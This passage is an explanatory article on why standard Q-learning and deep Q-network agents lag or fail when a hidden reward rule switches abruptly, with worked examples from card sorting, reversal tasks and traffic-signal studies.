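# Why standard reinforcement learning agents fail when the reward rule changes without warning

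## The task, the hidden rule and the two learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the outcome, and it comes to prefer the actions that have scored well. The standard methods rely on a fixed reward rule. When the rule changes without warning, the agent keeps choosing the actions that used to score well, and if the rule changes often, it may learn almost nothing.

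Clinicians use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to assess mental flexibility, particularly in people with frontal lobe damage. The participant sees four key cards. In the version used in *Computational Modeling for Neuropsychological Assessment of Bradyphrenia in Parkinson's Disease* (Steinke, Lange and colleagues, 2020), these show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue balls. The participant then gets stimulus cards one at a time and must match each to a key card by colour, shape or number, depending on the current rule. For example, a card with two blue triangles goes with the red triangle under the shape rule, the blue balls under the colour rule and the two stars under the number rule (*A Bayesian brain model of adaptive behavior*). The examiner says only "right" or "wrong". In the standard procedure described in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive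 control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019), the examiner changes the rule without warning after ten correct sorts.

Qin, Menara and colleagues (2022) turned the test into a problem for learning programs in *Representation Learning for Context-Dependent Decision-Making*, and most of the vocabulary comes from their version. The *state* is what the agent can see when it chooses, in this case the stimulus card. Four colours, four shapes and four numbers make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. The *action* is the choice of one of four key cards. The *reward* is 1 for a correct sort and 0 for a wrong one. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *rule* is the hidden condition that decides which action earns the reward; many papers call it the context, the task or the mode. Qin and colleagues changed the rule every 20 trials.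 Each run of trials between changes is a *block*, and each change is an *abrupt switch*. For example, sorting by colour may earn the reward on one trial but not on the next, although the cards look the same as before.

The simulated agent gets a new rule after 20 trials, whether or not it has learned the old one. In the clinical test, the rule changes only after correct sorts, so a patient who never works out the first rule never gets a second one.

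The rules also sometimes agree on the correct pile. The card in Gläscher and colleagues' illustration, a single green triangle, matches the red triangle in both shape and number, so a "right" for that pile leaves both rules possible. Of the 64 possible cards, 36 are ambiguous in this way, and another four are copies of the key cards, which have the same correct answer under every rule. Only the remaining 24 have a different correct pile under each rule. Steinke and colleagues used only cards of this kind, while Qin and colleagues count all 64 as possible.

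A second task, the reversal task, has the agent choose between two options, one of which pays more often than the other. At a reversal, the better option becomes the worse one. Woo, Balaji and Soltani (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, simulated agents on this task, mostly with reward probabilities of 80% and 20% and with one unsignalled reversal in the middle of every 80 trials. The task has only one state, so the agent has two values to learn, compared with 256 in card sorting. The difficulty is that rewards are noisy. An unrewarded choice may mean that the options have swapped, but even the better option goes unrewarded on a fifth of trials. Card sorting has no such noise, so a player who has identified the rule and is told "wrong" after sorting by it can be certain that the rule has changed.

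In both tasks, the agent's choice affects only the reward on that trial, not which card comes next. Problems of this type are called *bandits*, after the slot machine. In a maze, the choice also determines where the agent stands next. A left turn at a junction may earn nothing and still be the right move because the corridor behind it leads to the exit. Traffic control has the same structure, as Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, because the length of a green light affects the queues that the controller will face at its next decision. The clinical card test is a partial exception to the bandit structure, since correct sorts eventually bring on a new rule. With fixed blocks, the agent's choices don't affect when the rule changes.

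### Q-values and how the agent updates them

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, can cope with mazes as well as bandits. It works with *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. *Tabular* Q-learning stores one separate number for each pair of state and action, which for card sorting makes a table of 64 × 4 = 256 entries. After every action the agent rewrites one entry:

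Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The letter b runs over the actions available in s′, so max_b Q(s′, b) is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much a unit of reward one step later counts now. The square bracket is the gap between the value the latest outcome suggests for the entry and the entry's current value. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that gap that one update closes, so α = 1 replaces the entry with the suggested value and α = 0 leaves it unchanged.

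Suppose an agent in the reversal task starts with a value of 0.5 for each option, as the simulated agents of Woo and colleagues do, and let α be 0.2 and γ be 0. The agent chooses option A and receives a reward. The gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a fifth of that is 0.1, and the value of A rises to 0.6. On the next trial it chooses A again and receives nothing. The gap is now 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the value of A falls by 0.12 to 0.48. The value of B is still 0.5 because the update changes only the value of the chosen option, so the agent now prefers B even though it has never tried it.

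With γ at 0, the term for the next state drops out, and Woo and colleagues' version of the update omits it. This does no harm in a bandit, because the next card is the same random draw whichever pile the agent picked, so the value of the next state gives no reason to favour one pile over another. The maze does need the term, because it lets a turn that earns nothing gain value from what lies beyond it. Suppose the left turn earns 0, its current value is 0, and the best action in the corridor beyond has a value of 10. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the value of the left turn rises to 0 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0) = 1.8. Repeated many times, this update passes the value of the exit back through the maze, one junction at a time.

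The update does not specify how the agent chooses an action. An agent that always took the action with the highest value might never retry one that did badly once. The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it values most, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. The random pick can also land on the favourite, so with four piles and ε = 0.1, the agent chooses its favourite 92.5% of the time and each of the other piles 2.5% of the time. Woo and colleagues instead use the softmax function, under which the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage in value.

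Exploration can also reveal that the reward rule has changed. Padakandla and colleagues describe a change that leaves the reward for the old best action the same but makes another action better. An agent that only repeats the old best action receives the same rewards as before, so it cannot detect the change.

A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and returns one Q-value for each action. Learning adjusts the network's weights, and because all states share those weights, an update for one card also changes the values of others. This helps when there are too many states to list, as in the Atari video games on which researchers at Google DeepMind made the method known. Their design also stores past experience in a *replay buffer*, where each item records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The network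 trains on random samples from this buffer, which still holds trials from the old rule after a switch. The design also uses a *target network*, a copy of the main network whose weights are held fixed for a period and then updated to match the main network's. It supplies the term max_b Q(s′, b), so that the main network's training target does not shift with every adjustment. Qin and colleagues trained a very small network on card sorting, with three inputs for the card's shape, number and colour, 12 hidden units and four outputs, or about 100 adjustable numbers with the usual bias terms. They report no replay buffer or target network, so it is unclear how much of the full design their "Deep-Q-learning" includes.

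### The assumption that a switch breaks

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning's values converge with probability 1 to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each value separately, as a table does. A neural network does not store them separately, so the theorem does not cover a DQN. The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink over time, but slowly enough that its sum over all updates is infinite while the sum of its squares is finite. A rate of 1/n on the n-th visit to an entry meets both conditions. In the bandit case, this rate makes the Q-value the plain average of every reward the agent has received for that action in that state. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys explains that the rate shrinks because the agent already has many samples in a well-visited part of the problem, so one more should make little difference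 to their average.

All of this assumes that there is one set of correct values to converge to. Padakandla and colleagues formally assume *stationarity*, which means that neither the rewards nor the probabilities of moving from state to state change over time. An abrupt rule change violates this assumption. In card sorting, only the rewards change, since the cards keep arriving as before. With γ at 0, the correct value of putting the two blue triangles with the blue balls is 1 under the colour rule and 0 under the shape or number rule, so a single table entry cannot be correct under every rule.

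An agent can still perform well without the guarantee. If the blocks are long, each one is close to a stationary problem, and an agent whose learning rate stays well above zero may learn each rule in good time and lose only a little reward when the rule changes. Even Padakandla and colleagues, whose algorithm is meant for changing environments, assume that changes are rare enough for the agent to collect sufficient samples in between. Blocks of 20 trials are far too short for that when there are 64 possible cards, because each block leaves out at least 44 of them. In this setting, Qin and colleagues found that both algorithms did barely better than random sorting.

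### Signalled or hidden, returning or not

The problem a rule switch poses depends largely on whether the agent gets any notice of it and whether old rules come back.

Telling the agent which rule is in force removes almost all of the difficulty. If the screen displayed the word "colour" whenever the colour rule applied, the designer could make that word part of the state. The table would grow to 3 × 64 × 4 = 768 entries, each with one correct value that never changed, and the convergence theorem would apply again. With a weaker signal, such as a bell that marks the switch but does not name the new rule, the agent would know to distrust its values but not what to replace them with. *Non-Stationary Representation Learning in Sequential Linear Bandits* (Qin, Menara and colleagues, 2022), a longer treatment of the same problem, includes a comparison with an "oracle" that knows both when the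 changes happen and what structure holds after each one. No real agent can count on having that information, but the oracle's performance provides an upper limit for measuring how much performance other agents lose without it.

Human participants are often told part of how the task works. Steinke and colleagues told theirs what the three possible rules were and that the correct one would change from time to time. In the reversal experiment of *Computational analysis of probabilistic reversal learning deficits in male subjects*, participants were told in advance that the rule would change at various points and that they should respond differently once they were confident it had. Participants in both studies were not told when the changes would happen, but they still started with much more information than a Q-learning agent, whose table does not represent rules or the possibility of a new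 one. Comparisons between people and algorithms on these tasks need to account for this difference.

What an agent learned under an old rule is useful only if that rule returns. With three sorting rules, one must repeat by the fourth block, and a reversal task alternates between two rules (A, B, A, B). Peak and off-peak traffic alternate similarly. An agent that kept what it had learned about A could reuse it when A returned, whereas Padakandla and colleagues observe that methods which restart their estimates at every change must relearn A from scratch. If a road closes permanently, the old traffic pattern is no longer useful, and the agent should clear it from its table as quickly as possible.

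These distinctions give four cases. When switches are signalled and the rules return, the agent needs only a separate set of values for each rule. When switches are signalled but each rule is new, the agent knows when to discard its values but must learn each rule from scratch. In card sorting and reversal tasks, the switches are hidden and the rules return, so the agent must work out from rewards alone that the rule has changed, but it could, in principle, recognise which rule now applies. Hidden switches to rules that never return are the hardest case, because the change is just as difficult to detect and memory of earlier rules does not help. Some tasks fall between these cases. Padakandla and colleagues, for instance, tell their agent the order of the environments but not when each switch will happen.

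## What has been measured when the rule switches

Qin and colleagues ran tabular Q-learning and a deep Q-network 20 times each on the card-sorting task, and both got near-random scores. Deeper and wider networks scored about the same. In a longer paper, they repeated the comparison with 10 runs per algorithm and got the same outcome. Their own algorithm, which looks for the sorting attribute instead of learning card by card, came close to an oracle that sorts every card correctly, so 20 trials of feedback are enough to find the rule.

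They attribute the low scores mainly to a shortage of samples. They estimate that filling the table or training the network takes more than 4⁴ = 256 trials, but each rule lasts only 20. They add that the agents don't know when the rule has changed, which lowers the score further.

A rough calculation supports the first part of this explanation. If all 64 cards are equally likely, a block of 20 trials contains about 17 different cards, so only about three trials show a card that the agent has already sorted under the current rule. Suppose a table-based agent receives a signal at every switch, clears its table, and never tries the same wrong pile twice for the same card. It would still be guessing on about 17 of the 20 trials, and its average score would be about 0.29. It would make an average of 1.5 wrong guesses per card before finding the right pile, or 96 for the whole set, so in blocks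 of 1,000 trials it would score about 0.90. Short blocks are therefore enough to keep an agent that starts each block with an empty table near chance, even if every switch is signaled.

The experiment covers one task and one switching speed, so it doesn't show how long a block would have to be before these agents began to learn. The text of the two papers gives no learning rate, exploration rate, discount factor or run length, and it reports the scores only as curves, with no stated average. These settings could affect the scores a lot. An exploration rate of 0.5, for example, would limit even an agent with perfect Q-values to an average of 0.625. Run length matters because table entries carry over from one block to the next, and a slow learner could settle on the choice that is right most often for each card, which would earn 9/16. The network also received colour, shape and number as values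 from 1 to 4, which gives the colours an order that means nothing in the task. The 10-run version comes from the same group, so it is not an independent replication.

### What a score near one quarter means

Some very simple strategies provide baselines for the agents' scores, assuming that all 64 cards are equally likely and the three rules are in force equally often. Random choice scores 1/4. An agent that has mastered the colour rule and keeps using it after a switch to shape also scores 1/4, because colour and shape point to the same pile on 16 of the 64 cards. An agent that only ever sorts by colour is right every time in a third of the blocks and a quarter of the time in the rest, so it averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

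An agent that learned a single rule and never adapted again would therefore score about twice as much as the agents in the experiment. Agents that score near 1/4 have not learned even one rule, so *perseveration*, continuing to follow the old rule after it stops earning rewards, cannot explain the result on its own. In theory, an agent that mastered each rule exactly as it expired would also score 1/4, because it would always be one block behind. But it would have to learn the correct pile for all 64 cards from a block that shows it about 17 of them.

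How much perseveration lowers an agent's score depends on the cards. On the 24 unambiguous cards that Steinke and colleagues used, an agent that follows the old rule scores 0 after a switch, and one that sorts by colour forever averages 1/3. Similarly, in a two-option reversal with reward probabilities of 80% and 20%, an agent that stays with the old favourite is rewarded on 20% of trials, while one that chooses at random is rewarded on 50%. A dip below chance after a reversal is therefore good evidence of perseveration. Qin and colleagues' cards cannot produce this dip, because an agent following the old rule scores the same as one choosing at random.

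People do much better than this when the feedback is clear. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which humans and macaques chose between two options, one that was always rewarded and one that never was. A single missing reward therefore showed that the options had swapped. Humans switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. The typical human made one error at a reversal and then chose correctly, while the macaques adjusted over several trials.

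The number of trials before an agent's preferred action is the newly correct one is its *lag*. Suppose an agent scores D on average during the lag and H afterwards. If the lag is L trials and the block is N trials long, its average score is

H − (H − D) × L/N

For card sorting, H is 1 and D is 1/4. For the 80/20 reversal task, H is 0.8 and D is 0.2. The table's values are for an agent that follows the old rule until the lag ends and makes no exploratory choices.

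| Block length | Lag | Card sorting (chance 0.25) | 80/20 reversal (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.813 | 0.650 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.850 | 0.680 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.985 | 0.788 |

A card-sorting agent that takes 20 trials to adjust to a new rule scores at chance in blocks of 20 trials, but loses only 1.5 percentage points in blocks of 1,000. In the reversal task, a lag of half a block is enough to bring the average score down to chance. The same agent can therefore look useless in one experiment and nearly perfect in another, so a score is a poor measure of its adaptability unless the block length is known.

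### Long blocks: agents learn, drop and recover

*Quantifying the impact of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning-based traffic signal control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) shows the effect of long blocks in a traffic simulation. The road network was a 4 × 4 grid of intersections, each with its own tabular Q-learning agent. An agent could keep the current green light or change it, and its reward was the reduction in the accumulated waiting time of the vehicles at its intersection. The learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.99.

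Every 20,000 time steps, the traffic switched between two patterns. In the balanced pattern, a vehicle entered each of the eight routes every 3 seconds. In the unbalanced one, a vehicle entered every 2 seconds on the west–east routes and every 6 seconds on the north–south routes. The total number of vehicles was the same in both, and the agents received no notice of the change. Unlike a new sorting rule, this switch leaves the reward formula the same and changes how quickly the queues grow. The consequence is similar, though, because the best timing of the lights changes.

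Around step 10,000, the total waiting time was about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 seconds under a fixed timetable that gave each direction 35 seconds of green. When the unbalanced pattern first arrived at step 20,000, waiting times rose considerably. Agents that could observe both the queues and the density of approaching traffic quickly returned to their earlier level. When the same pattern came back at step 60,000, their waiting times did not jump.

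Alegre and colleagues also tested agents that could no longer learn. At the first switch, they set the learning and exploration rates to 0, so the agents kept acting on the values they had learned under balanced traffic. Waiting times rose rapidly and then kept oscillating. This setup forced the agents to perseverate, and the result suggests that agents in the other runs recovered because they kept updating their Q-values. The old policy was still of some use because some decisions, such as changing the light when one direction is congested, are reasonable under both traffic patterns. Ambiguous cards in the sorting task help an agent with an outdated rule in much the same way.

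Recovery also depended on what the agents could observe. Agents that saw only the queues learned faster at first, since they had fewer states to explore, but they settled on a policy with longer waits. They also had to relearn the unbalanced pattern when it returned at step 60,000, because their updates had overwritten the old values. When queue lengths were recorded in 4 levels instead of 10, total waiting time after the switch at step 40,000 was up to three times as high. The density readings probably helped because they partly revealed which traffic pattern was in force, so the good recovery with full sensors is not a pure test of adaptation to a hidden rule.

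### Switches every 100 steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (Chalmers and Luczak, 2022) tested blocks of intermediate length. The first task was a bandit with seven options. One option gave a reward 90% of the time, one gave no reward, and the other five had random reward probabilities between 25% and 75%. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. Every 100 steps, all the probabilities changed places, and the best option became the no-reward one.

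One study compared conventional Q-learning with a version, inspired by a model of how neurons learn, that multiplies each update by the probability with which the agent chose the action. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned each algorithm's learning rate on separate instances of the task, allowing values up to 2. Conventional Q-learning usually ended up with a rate between 0.7 and 1.5, which is very high. At a rate above 1, an update overshoots the latest outcome. If an option has a value of 0.8 and the agent loses, which counts as −1, a rate of 1.5 takes the value down to 0.8 − 1.5 × 1.8 = −1.9.

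With a learning rate this high, the agent abandons its old favourite almost immediately. But one lucky win on a mediocre option can raise that option's value just as sharply, and the agent then settles on it too soon. Chalmers and Luczak give this as the reason the conventional agent loses reward after a switch.

The modified update avoids the problem by making the agent quick to give up a failing favourite and slow to adopt a new one. Suppose the favourite has a value of 0.8 and the other six options each have a value of −0.5. With a softmax temperature of 0.5 (a lower temperature favours the highest value more strongly), the agent picks the favourite about 69% of the time and each of the others about 5% of the time. If the learning rate is 1, a loss on the favourite lowers its value by 0.69 × 1.8 = 1.24. A lucky win on one of the others raises that option's value by only about 0.05 × 1.5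 = 0.08, whereas the conventional update at the same rate would raise it by 1.5.

Over 20 repetitions, the conventional agent collected more reward early on, but the modified agent soon overtook it as the switches continued. This advantage depended on the number of options. Chalmers and Luczak counted a new preference as formed once the agent's probability of choosing an option other than its old favourite, averaged over 10 steps, passed 50%. The modified agent took longer to form a new preference as they added options, but the conventional agent did not. With many options, the modified agent sometimes failed to settle on one before the next switch, and conventional Q-learning did better.

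The second task resembles card sorting more closely. The agent saw points from several clusters and had to assign each to one of four classes, and the class labels were shuffled every 100 steps. The conventional and modified updates ran on the same deep Q-network, with 20 hidden units, a target network synchronised every 5 trials and a replay buffer holding only the last 10 trials. Over 20 repetitions, the network with the modified update adapted to each shuffle, while the one with the conventional update adapted less effectively. Stale data can explain little of this difference, since the buffer held nothing from the old rule after the first 10 trials following each shuffle.

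This is the independent experiment most similar to the card-sorting one, and the conventional network did better than Qin and colleagues' agents. But the task is much easier to learn within a block. If the four classes are equally common, each appears about 25 times between shuffles, while a given card in Qin and colleagues' experiment appears about once every three blocks.

### Recent tests of deep agents

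Two papers from 2026 measured how standard deep agents respond to a single unannounced change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid with obstacles. They used a DQN and two other common methods, A2C and PPO, which learn from recent experience and have no replay buffer. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one part of the task and let the agents continue learning.

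In one condition, the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle both fell from 10 to 1, while the penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. The DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes averaged 0.594, compared with 0.687 when nothing changed. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the last 150, where it amounts to about 25 percentage points. Performance declined gradually and then partly recovered. This change was milder than a new sorting rule because the agent still had to reach the same target.

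In another condition, closer to a rule switch, Wibowo and colleagues shifted the agent's view of its surroundings by one cell in each direction, so that a familiar view could now call for a different move. The DQN's average fell to 0.479, a loss of about 55 percentage points over the last 150 episodes. Each of these figures comes from only five runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but all three methods did worse under every change than without one.

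In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) used Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. At the switch, the left and right controls swapped, so the correct action on each screen was reversed. Luo compared a DQN with Disco103, a learning algorithm that other researchers had found by automated search. Luo measured the area under the performance curve after the switch, which is higher when an agent recovers faster or reaches a better final level.

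Disco103 led the DQN by 0.516 when the DQN had its original replay buffer. When Luo gave both algorithms buffers of the same capacity, the DQN led by 0.090. Clearing the buffers at the switch increased its lead to 0.315. All three differences were statistically significant. How well a "standard" DQN appears to adapt can therefore depend heavily on how much old experience it keeps, a detail that Qin and colleagues do not report. Clearing the buffer at the switch also requires knowing when the rule has changed, which an agent would have to work out for itself in a task with hidden switches.

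## Why a learned value lags behind the change

Clearing the replay buffer removes old trials from a deep network's training data, but even without a buffer, an agent's Q-values still reflect the old rule. Each Q-value summarizes the rewards the agent has received for an action, and just after an abrupt switch, all of those rewards come from the old rule. The learning rate sets how quickly new rewards outweigh them.

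Take a bandit task, where γ can be 0, and suppose one option has paid 1 on every trial for so long that its value has reached 1. The rule switches and the option now pays nothing. Each further choice of it applies the update with r = 0:

Q ← Q + α(0 − Q) = (1 − α)Q

The agent therefore multiplies the value by 1 − α each time it picks the option, so after n such choices the value is

Q = (1 − α)^n

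With α = 0.1, this gives 0.9 after one choice, 0.48 after seven and 0.10 after 22. With α = 0.5, it gives 0.5 after one choice and less than 0.01 after seven.

The exponent counts how many times the agent has chosen that option, not how many trials have passed. The value of an unchosen option therefore stays the same, no matter how much reward the option now gives. To learn about the reward, the agent has to choose an option it currently rates as worthless.

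### A reversal, trial by trial

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1 and option B always gives 0. The agent has learned these values when the two rewards swap. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε are both 0.1, the agent picks at random on 10% of trials, and half of those picks are A. It therefore chooses A on 95% of trials and B on 5% for as long as it prefers A.

We can estimate the lag roughly by treating these rates as if they applied smoothly to every trial. On an average trial, A loses 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of its value, which leaves 0.905^t after t trials. B closes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of its gap to 1, which brings it to 1 − 0.995^t. The values are 0.111 for A and 0.104 for B after 22 trials, and 0.101 and 0.109 after 23, so they cross just after trial 22. By then the agent has learned very little about B, which now gives a reward of 1 every time, and its preference changes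 mainly because A's value has fallen so far.

In any single run, however, the agent either picks B on a given trial or doesn't. B's value stays at exactly 0 until the agent first picks it at random, which takes 1/0.05 = 20 trials on average. In 36% of runs it doesn't happen within the first 20 trials, and in about one run in ten it doesn't happen within the first 44. A's value keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so the agent prefers A at least until it tries B. One try raises B to 0.1, and A falls below that only after 22 unrewarded choices. Two tries raise B to 0.19, and A falls below that after 16. Across all such sequences, weighted by their probabilities, the average lag is about 28 trials, slightly longer than the smooth estimate. Twenty trials after the switch, the agent still prefers A in 74% of runs.

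Raising α to 0.5 makes the agent forget much faster. Two unrewarded choices bring A down to 0.25 and a single try brings B up to 0.5, so the agent usually changes its preference as soon as it has tried B once. But the average lag falls only from 28 trials to about 20, and nearly all of what remains is the wait for that first try. The smooth estimate is badly wrong here because it puts the crossover between trials 3 and 4, when most agents have not yet tried B.

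The agent takes even longer to switch if the option it prefers is still as good as before. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B's reward rises from 0 to 1. A's learned value stays at 0.5, so B's must rise above that, which takes seven tries at α = 0.1. If the agent tries B once every 20 trials on average, seven tries take an average of 140 trials. With α = 0.5, two tries are enough, but they still take an average of 40 trials.

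More exploration shortens the lag. With ε = 0.3, the agent tries B on 15% of trials, and in the original reversal the average lag is about 18 trials at α = 0.1 and 7 at α = 0.5. But after adapting, the agent still picks the wrong option on 15% of trials, compared with 5% at ε = 0.1. Assuming each block starts from settled values, an agent with α = 0.5 earns more reward at the higher exploration rate when blocks are shorter than about 130 trials, and less when they are longer.

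Bond, Dunovan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation in *Dynamic decision policy reconfiguration under outcome uncertainty*. They ran tabular Q-learning agents on a two-option task with unsignalled reversals, holding the learning rate constant and varying how randomly the agents chose. When reversals were more frequent, the highest-earning agents chose more randomly.

The same researchers also had people play the task. They used the feedback that players received to compute how strongly an ideal observer would believe in the better option. After a reversal, this belief took six to eight trials to recover. The ideal observer also estimates the probability that the options have just swapped, so its recovery time isn't a direct measurement of the players' beliefs. But it shows that noisy feedback contains enough information for a much faster recovery than a fixed learning rate of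 0.1 allows.

Three details of an agent's design can make the wait shorter than these figures suggest:

- **The rule for choosing.** Under epsilon-greedy choice, the chance of trying B is the same whether A's value is 1 or 0.01. Under softmax choice, it grows as the gap narrows. With a temperature of 0.2, the chance is 0.7% when the gap is 1, 8% when it is 0.5 and 38% when it is 0.1. A softmax agent that forgets faster therefore also explores sooner.
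- **The starting values.** If both values start at 0.5 and the agent has tried B only five times, without reward, B still has a value of 0.30. After the switch, A drops below that in 12 choices, and the agent moves to B without any random pick.
- **Ties.** At α = 1, one unrewarded choice takes A all the way to 0. Both options then have the same value, and an agent that breaks ties at random has an average lag of just three trials.

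The wait grows with the number of options and states in a task. In card sorting with ε = 0.1, an agent tries any particular pile other than its favourite only once in 40 sightings of the same card. A given card turns up once in 64 trials, so if the correct pile's value is 0 and the old favourite's is still above 0, the agent first tries the correct pile for that card after 2,560 trials on average, or 128 blocks of 20.

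### Averaging the whole past

All of this assumes a constant learning rate. A shrinking rate of 1/n meets the conditions of the convergence theorem and makes the Q-value a plain average of past rewards, but the lag after a switch is much longer.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 on each of 100 choices and then stops giving rewards. If an agent values A at the average of all its past rewards, the value after m more choices of A is 100/(100 + m), so it takes 100 unrewarded choices to fall to 0.5 and 900 to fall to 0.1. An agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 needs 7 and 22 choices. The averaging agent also takes longer to adjust when there were more rewarded choices before the change. After 1,000 rewarded choices, it would need 1,000 unrewarded ones to halve the value.

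In the two-option reversal with ε = 0.1, an agent that has chosen A 100 times has chosen B about five times. Using average choice rates again, A's value t trials after the reversal is 100/(100 + 0.95t) and B's is 0.05t/(5 + 0.05t). The two values cross about 103 trials after the reversal, and the first block lasted about 105 trials. If the second block is as long as the first, the agent starts to prefer B just before B stops being rewarded.

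The averaging agent weights a reward from the first trial as heavily as one from the latest. *A New Optimal Stepsize For Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2014) derives the step size that minimises the expected squared error of a value estimate. For a stationary problem, this is 1/n, which gives all rewards equal weight. When the rewards have no noise, the optimal step size is 1, so the agent should keep only the latest outcome. Card sorting has no noise, so slow averaging has no benefit there. Most other tasks lie between these extremes, with rewards that are both noisy and changing.

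### The price of learning fast

When rewards are noisy, a value learned with a constant learning rate never settles, because each new reward moves it by a fraction α of the latest prediction error even when the rule hasn't changed. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that, in the full algorithm with many states, the values converge to a fixed probability distribution rather than to fixed numbers, and that their variance does not shrink with further training. Averaging the later estimates does shrink it, but the average has a long memory and so adapts slowly after the rule changes.

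For a single option, the size of the fluctuation follows from the update. Let the reward have variance σ², independent from trial to trial, and let V be the variance of the value before an update. The new value is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the reward, so its variance is (1 − α)²V + α²σ². In the steady state this equals V, which gives

V = α/(2 − α) × σ²

An option that gives a reward of 1 on 80% of trials and 0 otherwise has a reward variance of σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard deviation of its learned value is then about 0.09 at α = 0.1, the same as for a plain average of the last 19 rewards. At α = 0.5 it is about 0.23, the same as for an average of the last three.

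The table shows these figures alongside the speed of adaptation. The lags are for the noiseless reversal with ε = 0.1 and settled values of 1 and 0, and the standard deviations are for an option with an 80% win rate.

| Learning rate | Unrewarded choices needed to halve a value | Average lag in trials | Standard deviation of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 49 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 28 | 0.09 |
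| 0.2 | 4 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.5 barely shortens the lag, because the wait for exploration already makes up most of it, but nearly doubles the noise. The low lag at a rate of 1 depends on the tie described above, and with noisy rewards a single unlucky trial would produce the same tie even if the reward rule had not changed.

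The noise does more harm when the options' values are closer together. In the 80/20 reversal task, the true values are 0.6 apart. If both estimates fluctuate independently, that gap is 4.6 standard deviations of their difference at α = 0.1, but only 1.8 at α = 0.5. Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 tries the worse option and wins, which raises that option's value from 0.2 to 0.6. A loss on the better option then lowers its value from 0.8 to 0.4, and the agent switches to the worse option after two ordinary events. At α = 0.1, the same two events leave the worse option at 0.28 and the better one at 0.72.

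The formula can also be used to estimate the overshooting in Chalmers and Luczak's bandit task. At a learning rate of 1.5, α/(2 − α) is 3, so the variance of the value is three times that of the individual rewards. For their best option, the value would have a standard deviation of about 1.04 around a true value of 0.8. Tuning still favoured rates of this size, which suggests that slow forgetting would have hurt the agent's performance even more.

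Variance is higher when errors come in streaks, such as a run of losses. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, derives a steady-state formula that covers errors correlated over time and reduces to the one above when errors are independent. If the correlation between two errors halves with each trial that separates them, the variance at α = 0.1 is 2.6 times as large as with independent errors.

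The best learning rate therefore depends on how often the rule changes. For a single jump of size d, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each choice, and the squared errors add up to d²/(α(2 − α)). If the agent chooses the option N times in a block, the noise adds Nασ²/(2 − α). The total squared error per block is

E = (d²/α + Nασ²)/(2 − α)

For the 80/20 task, d is 0.6 and σ² is 0.16. The total is smallest at a learning rate of about 0.28 when N is 20, 0.14 when N is 100 and 0.05 when N is 1,000. These rates make the value as accurate as possible, but they don't necessarily earn the most reward, and they don't account for the wait for exploration. An agent would also need to know the block length in advance to use them, so some methods adjust the learning rate as they go or try to detect the switch.

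Khodadadian's main result is a similar bound that covers any pattern of change. Its lag term depends on the sum of the squared changes in the true value, so abrupt switches increase it more than gradual ones. A jump of 0.6 in a single trial contributes 0.36, whereas the same change spread evenly over 100 trials contributes 0.0036. He also proves that, for a simple model with bell-shaped noise and over a certain range of total change, no estimator can beat a well-chosen constant rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it sees future observations. The trade-off is therefore partly a limit on what can be learned from noisy data, not just a weakness of this update. However, the worst case is over all patterns of change with the same sum of squares, and a method designed for rare, sudden jumps can still do better on those.

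*From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) reports a similar result from Q-learning simulations on a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 10 actions. Larger steps removed the error in the starting values faster but left more variance. After a switch, the old values are in effect bad starting values, so the agent faces the same tradeoff between speed and variance in every new block.

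### When the reward is several steps away

In a maze, an action's learned value depends on what comes after it, which adds another delay. Suppose an agent takes the same steps in every episode and receives a reward of 1 at the end. Without discounting, every step has a value of 1 after enough training, and then the reward disappears.

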